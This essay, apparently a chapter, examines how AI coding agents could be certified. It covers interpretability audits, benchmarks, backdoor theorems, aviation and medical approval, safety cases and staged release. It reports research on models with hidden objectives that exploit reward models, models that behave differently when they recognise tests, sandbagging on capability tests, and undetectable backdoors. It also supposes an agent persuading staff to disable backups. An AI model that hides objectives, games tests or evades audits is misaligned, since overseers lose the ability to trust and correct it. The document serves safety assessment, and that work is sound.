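In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators could find a problem without knowing what to look for. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly. Reward models, which score a model's answers during training, make systematic errors. The researchers taught the model about many of these errors and rewarded it for exploiting some of them. The model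 also exploited others that training had never rewarded.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. Three of them had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only query the model and did not find it. The successful teams' methods included attacks on the model's behaviour, searches of its training data, and sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that people can recognise what each feature represents.

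This result shows that an audit can uncover an objective its investigators did not know about. It doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, because the successful teams had two advantages, either of which could have been decisive. A team that finds documents about reward-model errors in the training data has a strong clue before it examines any activations. With only four teams, differences in skill or luck could also have affected the outcome.

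### Suppressing the signs of a test

An agent may behave differently because it is being tested. Behavioural tests struggle with this problem, but interventions on the agent's activations can address it. Investigators look for a direction in the activations that separates transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, suppress it, and run the tests again. If behaviour gets worse, the original results were probably too favourable. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Anthropic analysed internal activations during a safety audit of Claude in 2025. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that suppressing representations related to being tested increased misaligned behaviour in some cases.

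Such an experiment could provide the estimate of the effect's sign and size that cheema found missing from Anthropic's later audits. Suppose the coding agent makes no unauthorised deletions in 3,000 ordinary tests but makes 30 when the company suppresses the direction. On a simple reading, the agent would fail about 1% of the time if it did not recognise the tests.

The company needs a control before it can accept that reading. If suppressing random directions of the same size also causes about 30 unauthorised deletions, the intervention has probably just damaged the agent. Even if it doesn't, users will get the unaltered agent, and real tasks may contain positive signs of real use, which removing signs of a test does not add. If the intervention changes nothing, that result is also hard to interpret, because the agent may also recognise tests through activations that the intervention left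 alone.

### Comparing inspection with an equal behavioural baseline

Evidence from inside a model is worth having only if it reveals something that the same effort spent on behavioural testing would not. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark around this comparison. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B-instruct, a small Google model, to follow hidden rules. Each rule was a decision tree that gave a yes-or-no output based on one to four of ten fields, such as a user's authorisation and the level of oversight. The rules covered decisions about buying a car, choosing a film and violating a safety policy.

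A third of the copies learned only to give answers. Another third also learned to explain them with the true rule. The rest learned to explain them confidently with a false rule based on entirely different fields.

For each copy, a predictor received the model's answers to ten randomly chosen inputs and had to predict its answers to 90 others. The predictor was a pair of language models. GPT-5.1 guessed the rule, and GPT-4.1 applied the guess. The predictor received the same ten answers every time, plus at most one other source of information. The table gives the share of correct predictions for the main sources.

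| Information added to the ten answers | Models trained without explanations | Models with true explanations | Models with false explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

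A gradient measures how much a small change to the representation of each field would move the model towards "yes" or "no". Relevance patching, a related method, scores how much each field contributes to the answer. These methods improved predictions by about three to five percentage points when explanations were absent or false. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable gain. Neither did the logit lens, which translates intermediate activations into the words they would make most likely as output.

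The middle column shows why the baseline matters. If Zhong and colleagues had compared relevance patching only with the ten answers, inspection would have seemed to add 6.4 points. But asking the model to explain itself added 8.8 points. They call this the elicitation confounder: an investigator may credit a white-box tool with finding something that a better question would have revealed.

They also prove a limit on what a tool can add. Let X be a new input and Y the model's answer to it. Let D be the answers already seen, V the model's explanation and W the tool's output. If I is the information, in nats, that W gives about Y beyond what D, V and X already give, then the best achievable accuracy rises by at most

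√(I/2)

A tool that adds 0.005 nats of information can therefore improve predictions by at most five percentage points. A tool that provides only information already in the answers and explanation can't improve predictions at all, however much of the network it examines.

Another baseline in the experiment used no language model. A program generated decision trees, kept those consistent with the ten answers, and took a majority vote. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three groups, and came within 0.2 points of relevance patching when explanations were false. The program had no access to the models' internals, but it was given the form of the rules. As with the parity functions described earlier, knowledge of the possible rules supplied some of the information that an investigator might hope to get from inspection. In practice, investigators can't assume that a coding agent follows a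 short decision tree.

Inspection did better at identifying which fields a rule used. Zhong and colleagues measured this with an F1 score, which is high only if the predictor names most of the relevant fields and few irrelevant ones. For models trained without explanations, relevance patching raised the score from 61.6% to 78.4%. This improvement may be more useful to an assessor than the gain in accuracy. If inspection suggested that the coding agent relies on folders, the company would know which feature to vary in its next tests.

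The better methods seem to have worked because they measured a field's effect on the decision. In one part of the analysis, whether a field belonged to the rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in relevance-patching scores beyond what the field's name and value explained. It accounted for 19% with gradients and at most 2.3% with the other methods. Scores from the logit lens, one of those other methods, mostly reflected which field was being measured, and a model can represent a field in detail without using it.

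Predictions remained poor for the harder rules. With four relevant fields, every method was about 57% to 61% accurate, not far above guessing. Zhong and colleagues also had an AI agent search for better tools. It tried 78 variants in about 25 hours and improved on relevance patching by one or two points, mostly within the margin of error.

These results came from favourable conditions, with a small model, clearly labelled fields and a rule that training had recently added. However, the predictor could not choose its ten inputs, and a real investigator who chose them well might learn more from behaviour alone. The 90 other inputs also had the same format as the first ten, so the benchmark measures how quickly someone can work out a rule and does not test whether the rule holds in new conditions. Even the best average accuracy, about 82%, is far too low to certify a failure rate of one in 1,000.

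Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench, a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did. They argue that researchers should judge interpretability by the decisions it improves and compare it with such alternatives.

### How much of the white-box theorem comes from inspection

A theorem by Srivastava appears to give inspection a decisive advantage. It applies to the unsafe agent from the previous section, whose trigger appears in one of every 20,000 test tasks and half of all real tasks. According to the theorem, an evaluator with a probe for the trigger can estimate the agent's deployment risk to any chosen accuracy with a calculable number of samples.

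The evaluator first runs the probe on real tasks to find how common the trigger is. Let α₀ be the probability that the probe correctly clears a task without the trigger, and α₁ the probability that it correctly flags a task with one. The probe's quality is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1, which is zero for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. If it flags a share q of real tasks, the estimated share with the trigger is

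p = (q − (1 − α₀))/γ

A probe that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of task has γ = 0.9. If it flags half of all real tasks, p is (0.5 − 0.05)/0.9, or 50%. The evaluator then uses graded test tasks to estimate how often the agent fails with and without the trigger, and combines the two rates in the proportions found in use. According to the theorem, the estimate is within r of the true risk with probability at least 1 − η if she has at least

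18 ln(12/η)/(γ²r²)

real tasks and the same number of test tasks.

Unlike the behavioural evaluator, this one has the probe and a sample of real tasks. The sample alone is enough if she can grade the results. For a margin of one percentage point and 95% confidence, she needs 18,445 graded real tasks under Hoeffding's inequality, and no probe. Under the theorem, she needs about 1.2 million real tasks and as many test tasks with the probe in the example, or nearly a million of each with a perfect probe. Ten graded real tasks would almost certainly show that this agent is unsafe.

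The theorem could still help an evaluator who can collect real tasks but cannot grade them. The evaluator would have to estimate the failure rate on triggered tasks from the tests, where only about 61 of the 1.2 million tasks would contain the trigger. A 95% accurate probe would flag about 58 of those along with about 61,000 ordinary tasks, so the average failure rate among flagged tasks would be only about 0.1%.

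The paper's formula for correcting the probe's mistakes does not solve this problem, because its proof drops a factor that depends on how common the trigger is. On these tests, the formula gives a failure rate of about 0.1% on triggered tasks, when the true rate is 100%, so the final estimate of deployment risk is about 0.05% instead of 50%. A corrected formula could recover the true failure rate from the 61 triggered tasks, but a test of 3,000 tasks would probably contain no triggered tasks, and then no formula could recover it.

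The probe would warn the company that its tests lacked something common in real use. It would flag about 50% of real tasks but only 5% of test tasks, and running it on a few dozen of each would make the difference obvious before anyone graded a result. But the theorem assumes an accurate probe for the right trigger. To build one, the evaluator must already have found the trigger or have examples of its effects, which is most of her original problem.

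### Proofs that use an explanation

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) show how an explanation of a network's workings can support a guarantee about its performance (*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*). They trained 151 small networks to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are about 16.8 million (64⁴) possible sequences, so a computer can run a network on all of them and prove its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% across the networks. This method treats the network as a black box and becomes infeasible as the sequences get longer.

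The researchers then studied how the networks work. Each has a single attention head, a component that decides how much weight to give each number in the sequence. It gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number smaller by 1. The network copies the numbers to its output in proportion to these weights, so it usually outputs the largest. If the sequence is 50, 49, 49, 49, the 50 receives about 53% of the weight. If the other three numbers are 40, the 50 receives practically all the weight.

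A proof based on this explanation combines a program with a theorem. The program calculates a number from a network's weights, and the theorem shows that, for every network of this design, this number is no higher than the network's true accuracy. Where the explanation doesn't account for part of the network's behaviour, the program uses the worst case. An incorrect or incomplete explanation therefore lowers the guaranteed accuracy but can't make the guarantee false.

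One of the proofs uses the structure of the attention head. Gross and colleagues show that if a network answers correctly on certain related sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also answer correctly on the original sequence. The program therefore only has to check these simpler cases, and it can ignore most differences in order. The table compares this proof with the exhaustive method and with two shorter proofs that rely more on the explanation.

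| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the simple pattern in the attention weights | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without combining related worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ because of how the program adds up worst cases. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts. For one input the parts are 10 and 0, and for another they are 0 and 10. The sum is always 10, but a proof that takes the worst value of each part separately can guarantee only 0. Someone who understands that both parts depend on the same number can have the program combine them before taking the worst case. For this network, that understanding doubled the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

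Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs generally needed more understanding of the network and gave weaker guarantees. When proofs of similar length relied on a simplified account of the attention weights, their guarantees were stronger for networks that the account fitted more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore uses compact proofs to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism by whether it yields a tight bound from a short calculation.

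A held-out test is more practical if the assessor only needs average accuracy. A few thousand random sequences would support a figure well above 95.3%, though only with a stated level of confidence. The proof has no sampling error, and it shows that the network answers particular sequences correctly without running it on them. Gross and colleagues note that the method extends easily to other input distributions, so someone could recalculate the guarantee for a different mix of sequences without retesting the network. Safety assessors want this kind of extension to untested inputs.

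The main obstacle to scaling is error that accumulates through the network. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of four matrices in the attention calculation, each error was small. But they could not rule out that the errors reinforced one another, so the bound was useless even though the actual combined error was small. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why such errors don't build up.

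Later work has made the method more general without making it practical for large models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) addresses another bottleneck, which is that someone had to write each proof by hand for each model and task. It starts from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes activations at many layers with one set of features, and outlines a procedure for turning any crosscoder into a proof. If e is the error bound at one layer and the next layer can magnify differences by a factor of up to K, the bound at the next layer is

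K·e + (new error at that layer)

With K = 2 and a new error of 0.01 at each layer, the bound exceeds 10 after ten layers.

The experiments mainly used a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. The procedure gave informative bounds within a single layer of one type, but not for the whole model. The main source of error the paper studies is interaction between features. On average, the strongest feature at each artificial neuron accounted for only 30% of the total signal, so a proof that considers one feature at a time leaves out too much. A modified training method raised this share to 80%, but made the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activations 20% less accurate.

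A compact proof also needs a mathematical definition of success, which exists for "Output the largest number" but not for "Delete only the files that the user wants deleted". The range of requests that users may send has no mathematical definition either. The company might prove something narrower, such as that the agent never issues a delete command unless a separate program has recorded the user's approval. But if the company can build such a program, it can also block unapproved commands outside the model, without proving anything about the network.

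### Behaviour that inspection cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some behaviour can stay hidden even from someone with full access to the weights. They consider a client who pays an outside provider to train a classifier. A dishonest provider builds in a backdoor, which lets anyone with a secret key change the classifier's output for any input by altering that input slightly.

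The first construction works for any classifier, and evaluators who can only query the classifier cannot detect the change. Without the key, no feasible amount of computation will find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original differ. Evaluators cannot detect the second construction even if they have the weights and the training data. The provider follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with the procedure's random numbers. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient method can then distinguish the result from an honestly trained classifier.

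This stronger result limits proofs of robustness, which show that small changes to an input never change the answer. In the altered classifier, every input has a small change that does change the answer, so a sound verification program cannot certify it. If an efficient program regularly certified honest classifiers from the same training procedure, it would distinguish them from the altered ones, which the theorem rules out. An efficient and sound program must therefore reject nearly all the honest classifiers too.

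Goldwasser and colleagues prove the stronger result only for two simple types of model, both built on randomly chosen features, and leave open whether it extends to other popular training methods. The result also assumes a dishonest trainer, so it is not evidence that ordinary training hides behaviour in this way. For a company that trains its own agent, the more relevant lesson is that evidence about the training process can succeed where inspecting the model fails. The client in their example could supply the random numbers and demand proof that the provider used them. This helps less when the client also relies on the provider's expertise, because there is no agreed procedure to check.

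The backdoor, like the hidden block of failures described earlier, does not invalidate the statistical certificate. The danger comes from someone who has the key and chooses the inputs.

### When to trust an explanation

Most explanations fail for more ordinary reasons. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three common faults in the internal features that researchers identify. Changing a feature often affects several behaviours at once, the same change may work on one input and fail on a similar one, and several features may appear to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to choose between them. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) argues for using evidence about mechanisms in audits and certification, but also warns that several explanations may fit the same behaviour and that a persuasive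 story can give false confidence in a model's safety.

Lee and colleagues illustrate the ambiguity with a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose a masculine word might respond to doctors or to men, and the training text cannot show which. The company would have the same problem if it trained its approval probe on the original test tasks, where users approved exactly the deletions that involved temporary folders. The probe could score perfectly on held-out tasks while detecting temporary folders rather than approval, which would repeat the mistake in the behavioural test.

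A feature can also fail when the kind of text changes. Lee and colleagues cite a case where researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature linked to a model's refusals in chat conversations. The feature did not carry over to ordinary web text in the same model. A coding company that found a "do not delete" feature in short test tasks would therefore have to check it again in long sessions, with other tools and in other programming languages.

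Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability can be a form of evaluation if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. For the coding agent, a falsifiable claim might be that suppressing a particular signal will stop the agent from deleting temporary files without approval but won't affect approved deletions. The company should write down beforehand which results would refute the claim. To show that the claim is reproducible, a second team should find the same signal using different tasks, and suppressing it should have the same effect on all of them.

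Prediction is the hardest of the three requirements and the most relevant to certification. The team would have to choose a kind of task that nobody has tested, predict how the agent will behave on it, and then run the test. A series of correct predictions about unfamiliar tasks would give the company more reason to trust the explanation on the next one, but the company would still have to estimate how often such predictions fail.

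## How opaque systems are approved in practice

Regulators regularly approve things that nobody fully understands. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, although researchers still cannot fully explain how the drugs cause unconsciousness. Regulators rely on tests, limits on use and the power to withdraw approval later. The coding company could seek approval for its agent on the same basis, but the conditions that make this reasonable elsewhere may not hold for an AI agent.

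### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is working out how manufacturers could certify machine-learning components. Its concept paper of March 2024 covers systems that assist people and systems that act under human oversight. Engineers normally certify aircraft software by tracing each requirement through the design to the code. This is difficult for a neural network because its behaviour comes from training on data, so the agency adds "learning assurance" to control the data, the training and the tests.

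One objective requires applicants to provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds". The generalisation gap G is the difference between a model's error in development and its error in operation, and a bound keeps G below a chosen tolerance with probability at least 1 − δ. As an example, the agency gives a bound of the kind that Vapnik and Chervonenkis derived. For a family of models with VC dimension d and N training examples, it is

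G < √((d · log(2N/d) + log(1/δ))/N)

If d is one million, guaranteeing a gap of at most one percentage point takes about 124 billion examples. The agency acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data. For now, it points applicants to bounds that do not depend on the model's complexity and come from a large separate test set, as in the held-out test described earlier. Under a further objective, applicants must check the promised bound against the test data.

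The coding company could therefore already use the statistical core of aviation's approach. Much of the remaining work concerns the assumptions behind the test. Applicants must declare an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the component has to work. For a camera that helps a pilot land, this might include brightness, blur and weather. They must then show that their data cover the domain. One suggested method divides the domain into boxes, one for each combination of parameter ranges, and counts the examples in each box. Five parameters with ten ranges each give 100,000 boxes, but 20 parameters give 10²⁰, far too many to fill.

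The agency also guards against fitting a system to its test. It requires independent data for training, validation and testing, and applies this more strictly to critical systems. If engineers change the data or the training after a poor test result, the agency warns that they may need a new test set. Applicants must also test the system with sensor noise, edge cases, inputs from outside its domain and inputs designed to fool the model. In operation, the system must monitor whether it is still inside its domain, detect unfamiliar inputs and record data. The agency does not currently accept systems that keep learning in use, because its guidance does not cover them.

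These objectives require applicants to state how explainable their chosen model is, but not to give a complete account of its internal computation. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks for explanations of a system's function, limits and outputs that suit its context of use. It also wants the amount of evidence to depend on how much people rely on the system. A tool may need no qualification of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs.

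EASA is still developing the framework. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications, which it describes as a response to the EU AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. A new draft of the concept paper followed in June 2026.

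The coding company could also declare a domain for its agent. It might authorise the agent only for projects that are below a certain size, have a current backup and use no shared servers. A separate program could reject all other tasks. This would bring the test and deployment distributions closer together. But the meaning of a request is harder to divide into ranges than brightness or altitude. A request to "tidy up the project" may fall within every declared limit and still mean something the test writers did not expect.

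### Medicine

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign patients to receive either a treatment or a placebo or usual care. If the groups are large enough and their results differ clearly, doctors can conclude that the treatment caused the difference, even if they do not know how. The result is an average for patients like those in the trial who are treated in the same way. Trials are usually too small to find rare harms. With 3,000 treated patients, a trial has a 74% chance of missing a side effect that affects one in 10,000. Similarly, 3,000 test tasks would probably miss an AI failure that occurs at that rate.

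Surveillance after approval can find these harms because it covers many more patients, including people too old or ill to join the trial. It can also show that a treatment works less well in ordinary clinics. But it usually lacks a randomised comparison group, which makes causes harder to establish, and doctors do not report every bad outcome.

For medical AI, this second stage is often missing from the record. Muralidharan and colleagues (2024, cited in Konrad, Adam and colleagues' *The Open-Box Fallacy*, 2026) reviewed documents for 692 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Only 62 devices (9.0%) had documents that included a prospective study for surveillance after release. Manufacturers may monitor some of the other devices in ways that the documents do not mention.

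Medicine's two stages work less well for the coding agent than for a drug. A drug stays the same after its trial, but a company may update its agent every few weeks, and each update weakens the case for relying on old results. An agent may also recognise a test and behave differently in it, which a drug cannot do.

### Approving a use rather than a model

Konrad and colleagues would build AI approval on these practices. They value evidence about a model's internals but consider it a fallacy to make it the decisive condition for deployment. One of their reasons is that a model's ability varies sharply between similar tasks. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, AI helped consultants with many kinds of work, but on one complex task, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer. Konrad and colleagues conclude that regulators should authorise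 particular uses, each of which must have six properties. The right-hand column applies these properties to the coding agent.

| Property | What the assessor asks | What the coding company might provide |
|---|---|---|
| Defined domain | How much real use falls inside the authorised use? | A list of permitted projects and a count of requests outside it |
| Independent checks | Can someone verify the outputs? | Records of approvals and file operations that the agent cannot edit |
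| Monitoring | Will someone detect failures and drift after release? | Audits of randomly chosen real tasks |
| Accountability | Who is responsible? | A named organisation for each deployment |
| Contestability | Can affected people get reasons and appeal? | A way to report a deletion and recover the file |
| Revocation | What would end the authorisation? | A failure rate, set in advance, at which the company withdraws the agent |

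Each property scores 1 if it is present and well documented and 0 if it is not, and the lowest score decides the result. Excellent tests therefore cannot make up for a missing plan to withdraw the agent. The paper's example of a badly governed use is COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider its scores, with cautions, but later research found that COMPAS predicted no better than a simple model with two features.

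A full score doesn't measure how often the agent fails. An agent that improperly deletes a thousand files a day could have all six properties if the company documents the deletions and sets the limit for withdrawing the agent above that number. Konrad and colleagues partly anticipate this, because a full score only allows an institution to consider approval. The institution must still decide how much risk to accept, which requires the kind of statistical certificate discussed earlier.

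### The comparison with surgeons

Konrad and colleagues point out that medical authorities can license a surgeon without a theory of how her mind works. The authorities rely on training, examinations, supervised practice, records of outcomes, liability and the power to revoke her licence.

Some of these reasons also apply to an AI agent, and a few apply more strongly. A company that hosts its agent can withdraw every copy within minutes. It can also examine the agent in ways that no board can examine a surgeon, for example by giving it the same case a thousand times, changing one detail each time and erasing its memory between trials.

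Other reasons apply less well to AI. In an essay for Warwick Business School, the behavioural scientist Nick Chater and the mathematical geneticist Simon Myers observe that we trust other people partly because they share our evolutionary history and cognitive architecture. This similarity helps make examinations informative. After examining generations of surgeons, a board has a good idea of how those who pass will perform in operations that the examination did not include. It has no comparable record for a new kind of agent, which may pass for reasons that no human candidate would.

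An agent can also do harm on a larger scale than a careless surgeon, who harms only her own patients. Every copy of the agent has the same faults, and a million tasks a day can expose them. Liability gives a surgeon a personal reason to be careful, but it can affect an agent's behaviour only through the people who build and deploy it.

Chater and Myers do not believe people explain themselves much better than AI systems do. Psychologists have found that people often invent plausible reasons for their choices without realising it. We come to trust each other by asking further questions, changing the assumptions and checking whether the answers stay consistent. Chater and Myers recommend questioning AI systems in the same way for as long as they are in use. They accept that a system could pass all these checks and still be unreliable, or even be trying to deceive the questioner. Human deceivers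 can pass them too, but we know from long experience roughly how common and how capable such people are, and nobody knows this about new AI agents.

### Claims that something is absent

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the evidence required depends on the claim. They consider behavioural evidence sufficient for claims about bias, robustness within stated limits and the presence of a capability. They consider it insufficient to show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals an objective throughout a test produces the same test results as a model without one.

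Their distinction between presence and absence also applies to capabilities. Completing a dangerous task in a test shows that a model can do it, but failing may only mean that the testers did not find the right way to bring the ability out. Seth and Sankarapu therefore include upper limits on catastrophic capabilities among the claims that behavioural tests cannot verify.

They also reply to the argument that aviation and medicine manage with behavioural evidence. Engineers and doctors understand comparatively well how their products fail, and physics or chemistry limits the conditions in which those products operate. Advanced AI models do not yet have such limits. This is a good reason to distrust a direct comparison, though a company can create some limits by restricting an agent's tools and tasks.

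Seth and Sankarapu do not think that interpretability is mature enough to close the gap. They propose a voluntary pilot in which an outside verifier reproduces three kinds of evidence inside a secure computing environment:

1. A linear probe must detect the relevant situations with an AUROC of at least 0.95.
2. Disabling particular components must change the behaviour by at least a minimum amount fixed in advance.
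3. A comparison of the model before and after safety training must show that the relevant internal structure emerged during that training.

The verifier would publish the outcome whether or not the evidence held up. Seth and Sankarapu believe probes and smaller interventions are feasible today on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full set of tests is not yet feasible on the largest models.

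The pilot would not establish whether a model has a hidden objective, which is the question that motivates it. It covers only claims that a verifier can decide on held-out examples, such as that the model refuses to help make biological weapons. The argument about identical records also applies to inspection, because a probe gives the same reading for a model with no hidden objective as for one whose objective leaves no trace in the activations it examines. Seth and Sankarapu hope that agreement between three kinds of evidence will reduce this danger. If the pilot fails, they would have regulators ask developers to prove narrower claims.

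Both of them work at Lexsi Labs, which is involved in interpretability research and could gain commercially if regulators asked for such evidence. This is a reason to check their account of the evidence carefully, but it does not affect the logic of the argument about identical records. They also recommend voluntary trials rather than a legal mandate.

Konrad and colleagues accept that inspection is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive objectives, but deny that every approval should require it. They cite a clinical study by Basu and colleagues that found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well a model's internal representations revealed hazards and how well its output reflected them. This shows that finding information inside a model does not by itself correct its behaviour. But a regulator deciding whether to refuse approval may only need to find the problem.

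Both papers leave room for approving narrow uses on behavioural evidence, and neither treats tests or interpretability as sufficient alone. In practice, they differ on whether a given approval depends on the absence of a hidden objective. If an agent works on copies of files and a person reviews every change, a hidden objective could do little damage before someone noticed. But approving an agent to administer a company's only backups depends heavily on it having no hidden objective, which nobody can currently verify.

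### Stating the assumptions in a safety case

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. Its value lies partly in exposing the steps that have no evidence. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, examine safety cases that rest on tests for dangerous capabilities. Testers first list the ways in which a model could cause harm. They then design proxy tasks, which are safer or simpler stand-ins for the harmful ones, and try to get the model to complete them. If it cannot, they infer that it is unlikely to be dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart identify three assumptions behind this inference:

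1. The testers have considered every relevant threat.
2. A model that fails the proxy task would also fail the dangerous task.
3. The testers have brought out the model's full ability.

The second assumption is a strong one, because a proxy task supports a claim of safety only if every route to the harm requires the ability that the task measures. Suppose testers want to know whether the coding agent could destroy a customer's backups, and they use finding the backup password as the proxy task. If the agent fails, the backups could still be at risk, because it might be able to persuade an employee to switch them off without ever needing the password.

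Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions for deliberate misuse, because experts can study what malicious people know and try. They see no clear way to justify them for a model acting on its own, which might deliberately do badly on the test or notice threats that people overlook.

Forecasts about future models need further assumptions. Developers often plan to stop when a model shows an early warning sign, such as a simpler version of a dangerous ability. This works only if the simpler ability always comes first, and early enough for testers to catch it before the dangerous one appears. Barnett and Thiergart say that nobody can currently predict how large the gap between the two will be, or whether there will be one.

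Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators make developers publish their assumptions and justify them to outside experts. Developers would have to stop development if the experts found the justification inadequate. Since Barnett and Thiergart believe that developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions, applying this rule strictly could halt a great deal of work on advanced models. Whether that is desirable depends on how large one thinks the risks are and how much harm a delay would do. Requiring developers to publish their assumptions is useful even without the rule about stopping.

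A safety case for the coding agent can also reduce the testing needed by covering the whole deployment. Suppose the agent makes an unauthorised deletion in at most one task in 1,000, and backups fail to restore at most one in 1,000 of the files it deletes. If each of those tasks involves one file, permanent losses occur in at most one task in a million, or about once a day. Certifying that rate by testing the agent alone would take about 3 million clean tasks. Certifying the agent and the backups separately takes about 3,000 clean tasks and 3,000 successful restorations, although the company can then have only 90% confidence that both bounds hold.

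The calculation assumes that the test restorations resemble the ones the company will need. It fails if the agent tends to delete exactly the files that the backup system misses, or if it can interfere with the backups. Seth and Sankarapu describe a general trade-off in which safeguards outside the model limit harm regardless of its internals, but only while those safeguards work.

### What the law asks for

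Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to evaluate those models, including by adversarial testing. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models. The code calls for qualified independent evaluators, with some exceptions, and adequate model access for evaluation teams. This access may include activations and gradients where appropriate, but developers can weigh the security risks of providing them.

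Seth and Sankarapu compared the access that 21 laws, guidelines and policies assume with the access that independent evaluators normally receive. They judge that developers meet Article 55 mainly with behavioural tests and documents, and that outsiders can only partly verify the resulting claims. They judge the gap to be wider for California's SB-53, which covers catastrophic risks that outsiders could not check with their usual access. These ratings involve judgement, and Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 texts, including these two, against the original wording.

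Other European laws already give outside assessors more access. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, note that auditors of very large online platforms can obtain source code and all relevant data, and that outside assessors of high-risk medical devices often review algorithms and training data. They want similar scrutiny of general-purpose models and compare current external testing to asking a machine whether it is safe. The comparison is unfair to tests that record what an agent does, but it better fits tests that rely on the model's own answers.

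More access to a model would help even assessors who do no interpretability research. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that evaluators may need to fine-tune a model and test a version without safety training, while the public uses only a monitored version. Both methods make it harder to mistake a model that does not show a capability for one that lacks it, and the tests are still behavioural.

### Refusing approval

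Refusing approval can require much less evidence than granting it. If the coding agent makes three unauthorised deletions in its first 300 tasks, the company does not need to run the other 2,700. An agent that failed an average of one task in 1,000 would fail three or more of 300 tasks only about 0.4% of the time. The company also does not need to know why the agent failed or whether it would fail in other ways.

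If the agent had completed all 3,000 tasks without an unauthorised deletion, the company would have learned only that such deletions were rare under those test conditions. That might not justify approving the agent, but three early failures are enough to refuse it. A refusal can also be mistaken, because some models behave worse in tests than in use, but this mistake leads to a delay or a lost product, and the developer can reverse it.

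Evidence from inside a model can also weaken the case for approval by showing that the tests are less reliable than they seem. Anthropic's investigators used interpretability tools to obtain the 36% figure for Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned earlier. That figure is a reason to trust the behavioural audits less, but it does not show how the model would have behaved if it had not recognised the audits.

### Staged release and its limits

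A company that cannot make its tests realistic enough can release the agent gradually. It might start with a few customers, check what the agent does, and expand only if the results are good. Each stage is a sample from real use, so the company no longer has to argue that its test resembles deployment. It must choose the early customers at random, because volunteers may have simpler projects or keep better backups than later customers.

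How fast the company can expand depends on how many failures it can tolerate. After n checked tasks without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the next stage has k times as many tasks, the expected number of failures in that stage is at most

(3/n) × kn = 3k

If each stage is ten times larger than the last, the company should therefore be prepared for up to about 30 unauthorised deletions at each step, whether from 3,000 tasks to 30,000 or from 300,000 to 3 million. If each stage only doubles in size, this falls to six. The company will usually see fewer deletions if it checks every task quickly and stops at the first failure.

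Here n is the number of tasks that someone has checked, which may be much smaller than the number the agent has completed. A company that runs 300,000 tasks and audits 3,000 of them has a bound of only one in 1,000. A company that plans several stages also needs a stricter standard at each one, as with repeated attempts at a test.

Gradual release is a sensible way to deal with deletions that the company can notice and repair. It fails for harms that must not happen even once, such as destroying the only copy of a hospital's records. Suppose an assessor starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and wants to be 99% sure that the next stage will pass without such an event. By the Bayesian formula given earlier, she could approve only 30 more tasks after 3,000 clean ones. After a million clean tasks, she could approve about 10,000 more, which the agent would finish in a quarter of an hour.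 Gradual release therefore cannot give her that assurance at any useful speed, however long the clean record becomes.

Monitoring has the same limitation, and it also depends on someone being able to act on the findings. A company can switch off an agent on its own servers, but it cannot recall a model whose weights it has published. Some harms also stay hidden long after the agent causes them. An agent that writes a subtle security flaw into a thousand projects may have a clean record for months.

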